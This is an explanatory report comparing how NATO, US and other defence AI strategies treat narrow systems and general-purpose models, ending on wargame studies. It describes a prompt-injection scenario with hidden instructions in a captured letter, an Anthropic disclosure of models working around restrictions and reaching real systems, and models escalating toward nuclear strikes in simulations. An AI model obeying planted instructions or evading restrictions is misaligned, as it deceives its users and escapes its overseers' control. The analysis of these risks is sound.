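# How military and alliance AI strategies treat general-purpose models and narrow systems

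## What NATO and defence ministries publish on AI, and the two kinds of system they describe

A defence AI strategy sets out what a ministry, government or military alliance wants to do with artificial intelligence, which dangers it expects, and what rules its own use must meet. The US Department of Defense launched one on 12 February 2019, according to its chief information officer, and NATO followed in October 2021. These early strategies suit software that does one job. NATO, for instance, committed its members to AI applications with "explicit, well-defined use cases". Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the same institutions have had to write about models that do many jobs, including some their makers never planned for.

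### What force the documents have

AI strategies differ greatly in legal weight. NATO makes every decision by consensus, without a vote, and describes the result as the collective will of its sovereign members. A NATO AI strategy is a political commitment between governments, and the published text contains no penalty for a country that falls behind. The six Principles of Responsible Use, which the allies adopted in 2021, do not change existing legal obligations. They are a "baseline" for members, some of which already had national principles.

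NATO's own bodies are under a stricter rule than its member governments. The alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which has one nominee from each country, is responsible for turning the principles into practical tools such as a certification standard. NATO's bodies must comply with that standard once the board issues it, but NATO says national governments may adopt the board's tools voluntarily. Nearly all the troops and weapons belong to those governments, so the stricter rule covers only a small part of what the alliance could do with AI.

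The Pentagon's current AI strategy is an order issued on 9 January 2026 by Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense). It is one of three memoranda of that date, which the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reviews for defence contractors. The text (Department of War, 2026) uses the words "I direct" more than a dozen times, nearly always followed by the office that has to act, and some of these orders have deadlines. Each military department and combatant command has 30 days to pick at least three AI projects to push forward. Hiring plans are due in 60 days, and the leading projects must show progress every month. The recipients are Hegseth's subordinates and must comply. One of them, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, told the force that execution "is not optional" in the Department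 of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which cites the Pentagon strategy as part of its authority. Hegseth also set up a board to waive rules that slow AI down, but it can waive only "non-statutory" ones, so laws passed by Congress still apply.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential directive that Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ranks above the Pentagon memo. It goes to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and a dozen or so other offices. The Department of Justice legal opinion *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* holds that such a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order and stays in force after a change of administration until a president acts again. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* notes that a later president can generally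 revoke an executive order, and the same is true of this directive.

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which NSPM-11 replaced, shows both halves of this rule. Joe Biden signed it in October 2024, and it stayed formally in force for more than sixteen months of Trump's second term, until a single sentence in section 3(f) of NSPM-11 ended it. In section 3(e), Trump also told the Secretary of War and the other agency heads to bring their policies into line with NSPM-11, so the earlier January memo is now subject to the June directive. Section 7(c) of NSPM-11 rules out any right that a person or company could enforce against the government in court. NSM-25 had the same clause.

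None of these institutions publishes everything. NATO's public texts of 2021 and 2024 are summaries, and Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (July 2024) reported that the full revised strategy had not been published. Hegseth's memo has a classified annex, NSM-25 had one, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11 within 90 days. If a public text omits a topic, that is only weak evidence that the institution has no policy on it.

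### A ship detector and a staff assistant

*Narrow AI* is a system that its makers build and test for one defined task. One example is a ship detector, a program that finds ships in satellite radar images, which a navy can use at night and under cloud. The satellite sends radio pulses down and builds an image from the echoes, in which metal hulls show up as bright spots on dark water. The detector takes in one image and produces a list of positions, each with a score for how likely the spot is to be a ship. A defence contractor or military laboratory would typically train it on thousands of radar images in which analysts have marked the ships by hand. It cannot answer a question in English. The fixed task makes it fairly easy to check. A tester runs it on images with known answers and counts the ships it missed and the oil rigs and small islands it mistook for ships.

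Staff officers in a headquarters spend much of the day reading and writing on a commander's behalf. Their assistant is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue text plausibly. Officers give it a question or an instruction, often with documents attached (many current models also accept images), and it produces text such as a summary, a draft order or computer code. A commercial company trained the model, mostly for civilian customers and before any headquarters had an account. Training usually happens in stages. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of text, and further training then teaches it to behave usefully. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it described the model as a sibling of an earlier one that it had trained to follow the instruction in a prompt. The military uses the vendor's model and adds a secure network, access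 to its own files and perhaps some standing instructions.

Nobody has a complete list of the assistant's uses. Breaking Defense reported that, in the summer of 2024, US defence and intelligence agencies were mostly using language models to summarise contracts, requests for proposals, logistics data and intelligence reports. In the most ambitious cases, they asked the models for possible plans. The same model could also translate a captured letter or write a retirement speech. A tester can't assemble a set of test cases, equivalent to the marked radar images, that covers all these uses.

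The Air Force deployed such an assistant, called NIPRGPT, in June 2024, and a similar platform, CamoGPT, was running by the end of that year. GenAI.mil, which gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, opened in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth's memo makes it one of seven priority projects, intended for three million civilian and military personnel at all classification levels.

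Several labels attach to systems like the staff assistant, and they overlap because each picks out a different property:

- *General-purpose AI* is the broadest. It means a system that can do many different tasks, some of them unplanned.
- *Foundation model* refers to how the thing came about: its makers train a large model on broad data, and they or others then adapt or prompt it for many uses.
- *Frontier model* is a matter of rank. It is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, and it drops out of the category when better ones appear, without having changed at all.
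- *Generative AI* refers to the output, which is text, code, images or audio. Most of it now rests on foundation models.
- An *AI agent* takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal.

A staff assistant that drafts a request for fuel is generative AI. It becomes an agent when staff connect it to the stock database and the ordering system, tell it to keep a brigade supplied, and let it work through the steps. Two of Hegseth's seven projects are about agents. One is for office work, and the other is for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

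The distinction between the ship detector and the staff assistant is less clear in engineering than on paper. A contractor can build a narrow ship detector by adapting a general foundation model already trained on millions of other images. An officer can also ask the staff assistant to find the ships in a radar image, and it will probably answer, though nobody may have tested it on that task. A *purpose-built military model* is one that a ministry trains on data it controls for a stated military use. It may be a ship detector or a language model, so who trained a model doesn't determine which kind it is.

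### From one strategy to the next, 2021 to 2026

NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021. In its announcement, NATO (2021) called AI the most pervasive of the allies' seven priority technologies, which included quantum devices and hypersonic weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public thirteen months later, on 30 November 2022. According to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025), it soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history.

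The Pentagon reacted first. On 10 August 2023 the Deputy Secretary of Defense signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which created Task Force Lima to evaluate generative AI, especially language models, and recommend how the department should use it. About sixteen months later, in December 2024, the department's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) recommended closing the task force and spreading its work among permanent offices. This would make generative AI part of the department's ordinary business, although the technology was still immature. The summary itself reported hallucinations (false output that reads as true), security weaknesses and a shortage of testing methods.

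NATO published its revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024, during its summit in Washington. In its announcement, NATO (2024) gave recent progress in generative AI and "AI-enabled information tools" as the reason for the revision. Heads of state and government endorsed the new text, whereas defence ministers had endorsed the 2021 version. Breaking Defense noted the revised strategy's optimism. The strategy warns heavily about disinformation but also calls for using generative AI "as soon as possible", without saying what for.

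Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), issued on 24 October 2024, goes further than NATO on one point. Section 1(g) states that many functions agencies have so far given to individual custom-built tools "may" be better served by systems that rely, at least in part, on a shared, multi-purpose AI. On that view, general-purpose models would take over some of the work of narrow systems as well as adding to it. The memorandum does not specify whether a ship detector is among the tools that should be replaced.

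After that, the American texts changed quickly, with the Pentagon strategy in January 2026 and NSPM-11 in June, while NATO's AI strategy stayed the same. NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, still lists the 2024 revision as the latest AI strategy, together with the 2021 text, under "Current strategies for transformation". Since that revision, the allies have endorsed a 2025 plan to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months at most, and a strategy on communication networks in June 2026. The need for consensus may be part of why the AI strategy has not changed, although NATO describes its negotiations as generally rapid. The current strategy is older than GenAI.mil, and its public version does not mention AI agents.

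### The four aims and the layout of NATO's strategy

The 2024 revision kept the four aims of 2021 almost word for word:

1. To lead by example and encourage the responsible development and use of AI for defence and security.
2. To speed up the adoption of AI and make it a normal part of how the allies develop and deliver military capabilities, while improving *interoperability*, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to exchange information and work together.
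3. To protect and monitor the allies' AI technologies and their ability to innovate. The 2024 text adds the management of related risks.
4. To identify and guard against hostile uses of AI. In 2021 this meant "malicious use" by state and non-state actors; the 2024 wording is "adversarial use".

General-purpose models did not change NATO's aims. The alliance paraphrases those aims again on its November 2026 page, with adoption first and responsible use second. The third is now support for innovative AI capabilities, with no mention of protection. This wording is a web editor's summary and probably not a change of policy.

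The differences between 2021 and 2024 are in the surrounding paragraphs. The public text of 2024 has twenty of them:

| Paragraphs | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Strategic context: generative AI, the 2021 principles by name, narrow AI against frontier and foundation models (paragraph 3), and open issues such as training data and energy |
| 5 | The four aims |
| 6 | Nine desired outcomes |
| 7–12 | Responsible adoption, testing facilities and the workforce |
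| 13 | Data |
| 14–16 | Safety concerns, disinformation and foresight |
| 17–20 | Partner countries, industry and research |

Paragraph 6 lists nine outcomes, up from six in 2021, and is the closest thing to a work plan. The outcomes include commitments in NATO's defence planning process (outcome 2), standards and assessment templates (4), continuous monitoring of AI trends (5), the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (6), and growing interoperability between "all AI systems" in the alliance (7). The rest deal with use cases, staff, international norms and the combination of AI with other new technologies. None of the nine separates narrow from general-purpose systems. Only paragraph 3 of the public text names both.

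The 2024 text can't fully replace its predecessor, because paragraph 2 only names the six principles. Their wording still dates from October 2021, when the ministers declared that the principles apply "across all types of AI applications".

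## How the documents draw the line between narrow and general-purpose AI

### One sentence in NATO's strategy

NATO's 2021 principles apply to every AI application, so it at first had no reason to define a boundary between kinds of AI. In 2024 it drew one in a single sentence in paragraph 3, contrasting "narrow AI, designed to perform specific tasks" with "emerging AI technologies, such as frontier or foundation AI models", which can do many things, including complex ones. NATO wrote that the risks, actors and levels of complexity differ between the two, but did not explain how.

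NATO's sentence begins with a separate claim, that AI "is becoming a general-purpose technology", and so runs together two meanings of "general-purpose". Economists use the term for inventions such as the steam engine and electricity, which spread into nearly every industry. In that sense it describes the technology as a whole, and it would be true of AI even if every AI system did a single job, as most electric motors do. The staff assistant is general-purpose in a different sense, which describes an individual system.

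NATO identifies narrow AI by what its designers meant it to do. For general-purpose AI, it mentions newness ("emerging"), rank ("frontier"), a way of building models ("foundation"), the number of uses and the difficulty of the tasks. A staff assistant that runs on a leading model has all five properties, but many systems have only some. A warship's defence computer that works out which of twenty incoming missiles to shoot at first performs a very complex task but has only one use. A small language model from 2023 that runs on a laptop has many uses but is no longer new or near the frontier.

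These borderline cases hardly matter in practice, because none of NATO's rules, in the nine outcomes or later in the document, depend on whether a system is narrow or general-purpose. Paragraph 12 requires test centres to determine whether "AI applications" are safe and consistent with the principles, whatever type of model they use.

The phrase "emerging AI technologies" reappears only in paragraph 14. NATO calls the safety concerns these technologies raise "significant, particularly for military use", and the next sentence proposes a diplomatic response, in which the alliance would use its convening power to influence international norms. The response adds no test or approval step and puts no use off limits. Paragraph 4 lists several problems that mostly concern large models, such as a shortage of public training data and the energy that heavy computing needs, but says only that they "merit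 NATO's attention". The public text therefore sets the same requirements for the ship detector and the staff assistant.

There is a case for leaving the definition loose, because thirty-two governments would have to agree on a sharper one and it could be out of date before they finished. But this makes things harder for the people who write NATO's assessment templates, because the 2021 principles apply to "applications" and NATO hasn't settled what counts as one application. A ship detector is straightforward, since it is one model, one system and one application. The staff assistant is one model with hundreds of uses. If each use is an application, then translating a captured letter and summarising a contract need separate assessments. If the whole assistant is one application, a single approval also covers uses that no assessor has looked at.

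### American definitions, from "frontier AI model" to "Super Intelligence"

American documents share a basic definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now codified at 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Trump used this definition in his January 2025 order on AI dominance, which appears in the notes of *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Hegseth cites the order at the top of his strategy.

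The ship detector easily fits this definition because it predicts that a bright spot is a ship. The staff assistant is a less clear case, because although it writes a retirement speech by predicting one fragment of text after another, the speech itself is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The OECD had a nearly identical definition and added the word "content" to it in 2023. The American statute still has the older wording, but no agency seems to doubt that it covers chatbots.

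President Biden's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) adds a second term, "frontier AI model", which it defines as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance". Performance is measured by widely accepted public benchmarks, or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capabilities. A model must be both general-purpose and close to the best to qualify, so even the world's best ship detector is excluded because it does only one thing.

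The definition does not explain "general-purpose" or set a numerical threshold for "near", and no official is responsible for deciding which models qualify. These gaps were tolerable in the scheme Biden built on the definition because participation was voluntary. Section 3.3(c) made the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, the government's contact for companies willing to have frontier models tested before and after release. The tests would cover dangers including help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.

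The Biden White House used the frontier line in deciding what to invite developers to do, but its rules for agencies' own use of AI depended on what the AI was used for. The rules applied extra safeguards to "high-impact" activities, which included any use of AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, human rights or similar values. A ship detector could be high-impact if officers relied on it to choose which vessels to board, while a frontier model used to write retirement speeches would not be.

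Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 treats frontier models as products to buy. The Department of War must deploy the latest ones within 30 days of their public release, and this is to be a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. The strategy has no list of definitions, so officials must rely on a product's reputation or the vendor's description to tell whether it is a frontier model. Some of the rules were clearly written with chatbots in mind, such as the one against ideological "tuning" that distorts answers to users' prompts, but their wording covers all AI models.

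NSPM-11 defines eleven terms, including "steerability", "chain of command" and "artificial intelligence", which is given its statutory meaning. It does not define "frontier model", although section 2(a) directs agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available" to their staff. The assurance requirements in section 2(c) apply to "all AI technologies adopted". When the White House replaced NSM-25 with this directive, it dropped the only formal definition of general-purpose systems in the main American national security documents and did not add a new one.

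Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in websites, policy documents and other materials, except where a statute fixes the term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order instead gives the term the existing definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3).

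The order's reasons do not match this definition. They are about "today's frontier systems", which do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", but the definition also covers systems that automate only one such aspect, including the ship detector. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, has said that Congress will reserve the term "Super Intelligence" for frontier language models that have reached or come close to superintelligence, which would restore a distinction between those models and narrow systems. Giella found both names in use across the executive branch in December, including on a State Department page that opens with "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

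The renaming may still have legal effects. Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, notes that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition, a period that ended on 28 November. If the draft covered only the most capable systems, it would restore a line like Biden's under a new name.

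### Other countries and the European Union

Defence texts elsewhere more often distinguish systems by the human role in the use of force. Britain published a Defence AI Strategy in 2022 and a rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, issued an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons in April 2021. Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on equipment that contains AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a civilian law, but it defines general-purpose models more precisely than any other text covered here.

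| Text | Term used | Definition given | Rule attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2022 and 2024 | AI | A family of "general-purpose technologies" for tasks that normally need human or biological intelligence | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| France, 2021 | Fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons | Whether the weapon can act outside limits that commanders set | No fully autonomous weapons; conditions on partially autonomous ones |
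| Japan, 2025 | High-risk and low-risk equipment | How far the AI affects the equipment's destructive power | Closer legal and policy review for high-risk equipment |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | A model of "significant generality" that performs many distinct tasks competently | Duties for the developer, with more for the largest models |

The British definition and the first words of NATO's paragraph 3 both use "general-purpose" in the economists' sense. The British definition covers both example systems. The French and Japanese categories don't depend on how general the model is. For example, a Japanese missile that recognises its own targets would be high-risk equipment no matter how narrow its software was.

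The EU's distinction is the closest to the one NATO outlined, and it carries legal duties. However, the AI Act exempts AI systems insofar as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to banks and to an army therefore still has a developer's duties, because the model is on the civilian market. The army's own system falls outside the act, as would a language model that a ministry trained purely for its own forces.

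The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, sets out how governments describe the human role in AI-assisted targeting. Their wording would apply in the same way whether a targeting tool ran on a narrow program or a language model. British doctrine refers to "context-appropriate human involvement", and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025. Australia did not sign the statement, and its position is looser. The Cove describes that position as permissive in form and aligned with AUKUS, Australia's defence partnership with Britain and the United States.

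### Lines by compute, capability and origin

Regulators can avoid arguing about what "general-purpose" means by setting a threshold for the computation used in training. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which was mainly about civilian AI, required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. Until the Commerce Department worked out technical conditions, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequences. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The EU's act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the strictest class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

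Engineers estimate the number of operations used to train a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so a staff assistant built on it is above the European threshold and below Biden's.

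The ship detector is far below both thresholds. If it needs 10¹¹ operations to process an image and trains on 10,000 images a hundred times each, training would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, since learning from an image takes about three times as many operations as processing it. The European threshold is about 30 million times higher.

Compute is useful as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it reveals little about how a system will be used. It also produces odd classifications, as when a contractor adapts a large foundation model to detect ships. The adaptation may take little compute, but if the original training counts as well, this very narrow system could end up in the same class as the staff assistant. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less compute.

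The Trump administration has used a capability test. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, three days before NSPM-11, creates the category of "covered frontier model". Several agencies are to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, sets the threshold for a covered model. Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out a compulsory licence.

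The ship detector would score zero on a cyber benchmark. The staff assistant's score depends on the vendor's model, and the headquarters that uses it may never learn the result because the benchmark is secret. A model does not have to be general-purpose to be a "covered frontier model". A program that only found and exploited software flaws could qualify if it were good enough, although it would not meet Biden's definition and would count as narrow AI under NATO's. The word "frontier" has different meanings in two documents that the same president signed within one week. In NSPM-11 it is an undefined term of praise for products that agencies should buy, while in the order on cyber capabilities it refers to a model that the government wants to see early.

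Systems can be sorted by origin, according to whether a company made the model for the open market or a ministry commissioned it for a military purpose. The White House draws this distinction in section 2(b) of NSPM-11, which says agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source technology, but may customise or develop their own when security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. NATO also touches on it in paragraph 4, which mentions the difficulties of using civilian products in a military setting.

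When systems are classified by origin, the typical ship detector is purpose-built and the typical staff assistant is commercial, but the reverse is possible. A navy can buy ship detection from a commercial satellite company, for instance. A model's origin helps establish who can change or withdraw it, but is much less useful for predicting how many tasks it will do.

### The line by function: Directive 3000.09

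The Pentagon's oldest rule in this area, Directive 3000.09, does not distinguish between types of model. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

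The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system is meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flotilla but not a type of ship, so a missile that looks for any frigate of a certain class is autonomous, even if an officer chose the class and launched the missile.

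Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. There are exceptions, for example for systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The outcome for the two example systems depends on the job:

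| Job | Ship detector | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Counts ships in a harbour for a report: outside the directive | Drafts a retirement speech: outside the directive |
| Suggesting targets to an operator, who chooses | Marks ships on a missile operator's screen: semi-autonomous, no senior review | Ranks the same ships for the operator: the same result, if it counts as part of the weapon system |
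| Choosing and attacking targets | Steers a missile to any ship of a given class: autonomous, two senior reviews | Picks ships and launches missiles as an AI agent: autonomous, two senior reviews |

The answers in each row are nearly the same for both systems but differ between rows, which is the main argument for drawing the line by function. The danger comes from what a weapon does to people, a vendor can't avoid the rule by relabelling its product, and the definition has outlasted several generations of AI.

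Its weak point is that a general-purpose system can easily move between rows. Moving a ship detector from the harbour report into a missile takes engineering work, and a weapons programme has reviews along the way. But a staff officer can move the assistant from the retirement speech to a list of targets by typing one sentence. Someone may launch a missile because of that list, yet no autonomous weapon exists because the list goes to a human, and the directive doesn't apply at all if the assistant isn't part of a weapon system.

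An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets or environment take it outside the scope of the original approval. This rule suits software that changes every few years, but Hegseth wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of release. If an autonomous weapon used one of these models, each replacement could require a new review. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Hegseth's waiver board might also be able to waive them, since the directive that requires them is department policy, not an act of Congress.

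The directive's testing rules also presuppose a machine whose states can be listed. Testers must look for new "operating states", and a change in the "state transition matrix", a table of how the system can move from one state to another, may mean testing the whole system again. An engineer can draw up that table for a missile that searches, tracks and attacks, but not for everything a language model might do in response to a new sentence.

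In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Secretary of War to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year because AI capabilities are changing so fast. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. The latest public version is still the January 2023 text, which does not mention foundation models, frontier models or generative AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate committee tried in the summer to put its own rules into law.

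Outside experts have mostly argued about the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, criticizes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, but wants the existing terms updated rather than replaced. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further and would treat the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system itself. That would close much of the gap around the staff assistant's target list. It could also cover Hegseth's project for battle-management agents, which might now pass as decision support. Even then, review would depend on the software's place in the kill chain, so a narrow program would face the same review as a general-purpose model in the same place.

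## The risks attributed to each kind

NATO's public strategy does not specify which risks belong to general-purpose models and which to narrow systems. NATO warns of "unintended bias" in data (paragraph 13) and lists accountability in "human-machine teaming" as an open issue (paragraph 4), but either kind of system could have both problems. Paragraph 14 discusses the safety of emerging AI without naming a particular danger. In the heading above it, NATO promises to minimise "adversarial interference", presumably attacks on the allies' own AI, but none of the three paragraphs under that heading describes such an attack.

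The Department of Defense's Task Force Lima was more specific in December 2024. It listed hallucinations, security weaknesses, limited testing methods and a lack of explainability, and it worried that staff would leak information to commercial chatbots. The task force looked only at generative AI, so we can't tell from its list whether narrow systems are any safer. Explainability is a problem for both. A modern ship detector contains millions of adjustable numbers, and no engineer can tell from them why one bright spot scored 0.9. The staff assistant can generate an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may leave out what actually produced that answer.

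### How a ship detector fails

A detector learns patterns from its training images. If those images show only calm water, then storm waves or drifting ice produce echoes unlike anything in them, but the program still gives each echo a score. A high score therefore does not rule out an unfamiliar scene. In paragraph 12, NATO addresses this problem indirectly by calling for test centres to try AI applications under varied conditions.

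An enemy can also deceive the sensor. Three metal plates at right angles send a radar pulse straight back to its source, so a small barge that carries a few of them can look like a much larger ship. Navies used radar decoys long before AI, but if the detector uses machine learning, an enemy with a copy of it can also try thousands of shapes and keep the one that fools it best.

Biased data causes errors that are harder to notice. A detector trained on images of many warships and few wooden fishing boats will probably be worse at recognising fishing boats. A system that picks out people may be less accurate for people of a certain age, sex or ethnicity, and those it misjudges may die. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that bias received more attention in the 2024 United Nations talks on autonomous weapons than in earlier years.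 Six countries, including Canada, Germany and Mexico, submitted a paper on it.

Another risk is overtrust. An operator who has seen a detector get it right 500 times may stop checking its output, which can be fatal in combat. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot was a narrow system with a fixed job, though it wasn't AI in the current sense because it followed rules written by engineers instead of learning from data. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the system worked largely automatically and that the crews had been trained to trust its software.

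*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), a paper from the AI Now Institute and the messaging service Signal, argues that three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, facilitated a large civilian death toll in the war in Gaza. None is a foundation model. Lavender scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to Yuval Abraham's 2024 reporting in +972 Magazine, which the paper cites, it marked up to 37,000 people, officers knew that about one in ten was marked wrongly, and some spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. If those figures are right, the list contained up to about 3,700 mistakes. The figures come from anonymous officers, and the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists.

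### How a staff assistant fails

A language model can continue a text plausibly whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. If an officer asks for the range of an obscure missile, the model will probably give a figure in kilometres, and a false figure would read as smoothly as a true one. Developers can train a model to decline when it is unsure, but some have done this much more than others.

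The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the difference with a set of hard factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly, at 79% according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Astra therefore fails to answer at least 21 of every 100 questions correctly, and gives wrong answers to at least 12 of the 100.

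Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, so leading models differ more than tenfold. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so the effort setting can matter as well as the choice of model. A low rate doesn't mean a model has much knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is at 8%.

Accuracy has improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. The comparison with today's scores is rough, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October and removed those that had become too easy. The questions are also not about military matters, so a ministry would have to measure its assistant's error rate on its own work.

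Sensitive data can leak when an officer pastes a draft order into a public chatbot, because the vendor then holds a copy. Khlaaf and colleagues note that Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, compared any such input to a public release. Task Force Lima wanted to expand secured platforms such as NIPRGPT quickly to give staff an alternative to public tools.

A secured assistant brings a subtler problem, which the task force called "classification by aggregation." Unclassified facts can become classified when someone combines them. For example, a fuel delivery, a cancelled leave and a repair date may together reveal when a ship will sail. An assistant with access to a shared drive can combine such facts in seconds while answering an innocent question.

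Instructions hidden in the input are a danger because the officer's request and the attached documents reach the model as one stream of text, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish the request from instructions in the documents. Suppose a captured letter contains, in white type on a white page, an order to leave a certain bridge out of any summary. The assistant may comply and produce a fluent summary that omits the bridge. If the assistant is an AI agent with access to the ordering system, a hidden instruction could cause it to send a brigade's fuel to the wrong port. An enemy can also fool a ship detector, but can't make it perform a different task, because it can only produce a list of ships.

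Agents can also do damage when nobody is attacking them. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These incidents show that an agent can reach systems its developer didn't intend it to access, but they didn't happen in an armed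 force and don't establish how often a military agent would misbehave.

All these failures are harder to foresee when staff use the assistant for a task it hasn't been tested on. Good results on contract summaries are little evidence of how well the same model estimates enemy strength. Task Force Lima said leaders should deploy generative AI only "in situations for which it is well suited". GenAI.mil has three million potential users, so many of those decisions will be made by individual users.

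### Language models in wargames

Researchers have studied advice on whether and how to fight more than any other untested use. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated an invented world of eight countries for 14 turns. In each game, a single model played all eight countries, and each country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. They ran the game ten times for each of five models in each of three starting situations, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

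All five models escalated at the start, even in the neutral situation, which began without conflict, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation later. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral situation and 7% of those of GPT-4-Base, a version without the training that makes models safer and better at following instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results that Xu and colleagues obtained with 12 newer models in 2025.

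Such numbers are hard to judge without human results for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis near Taiwan to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models that simulated such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o only 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

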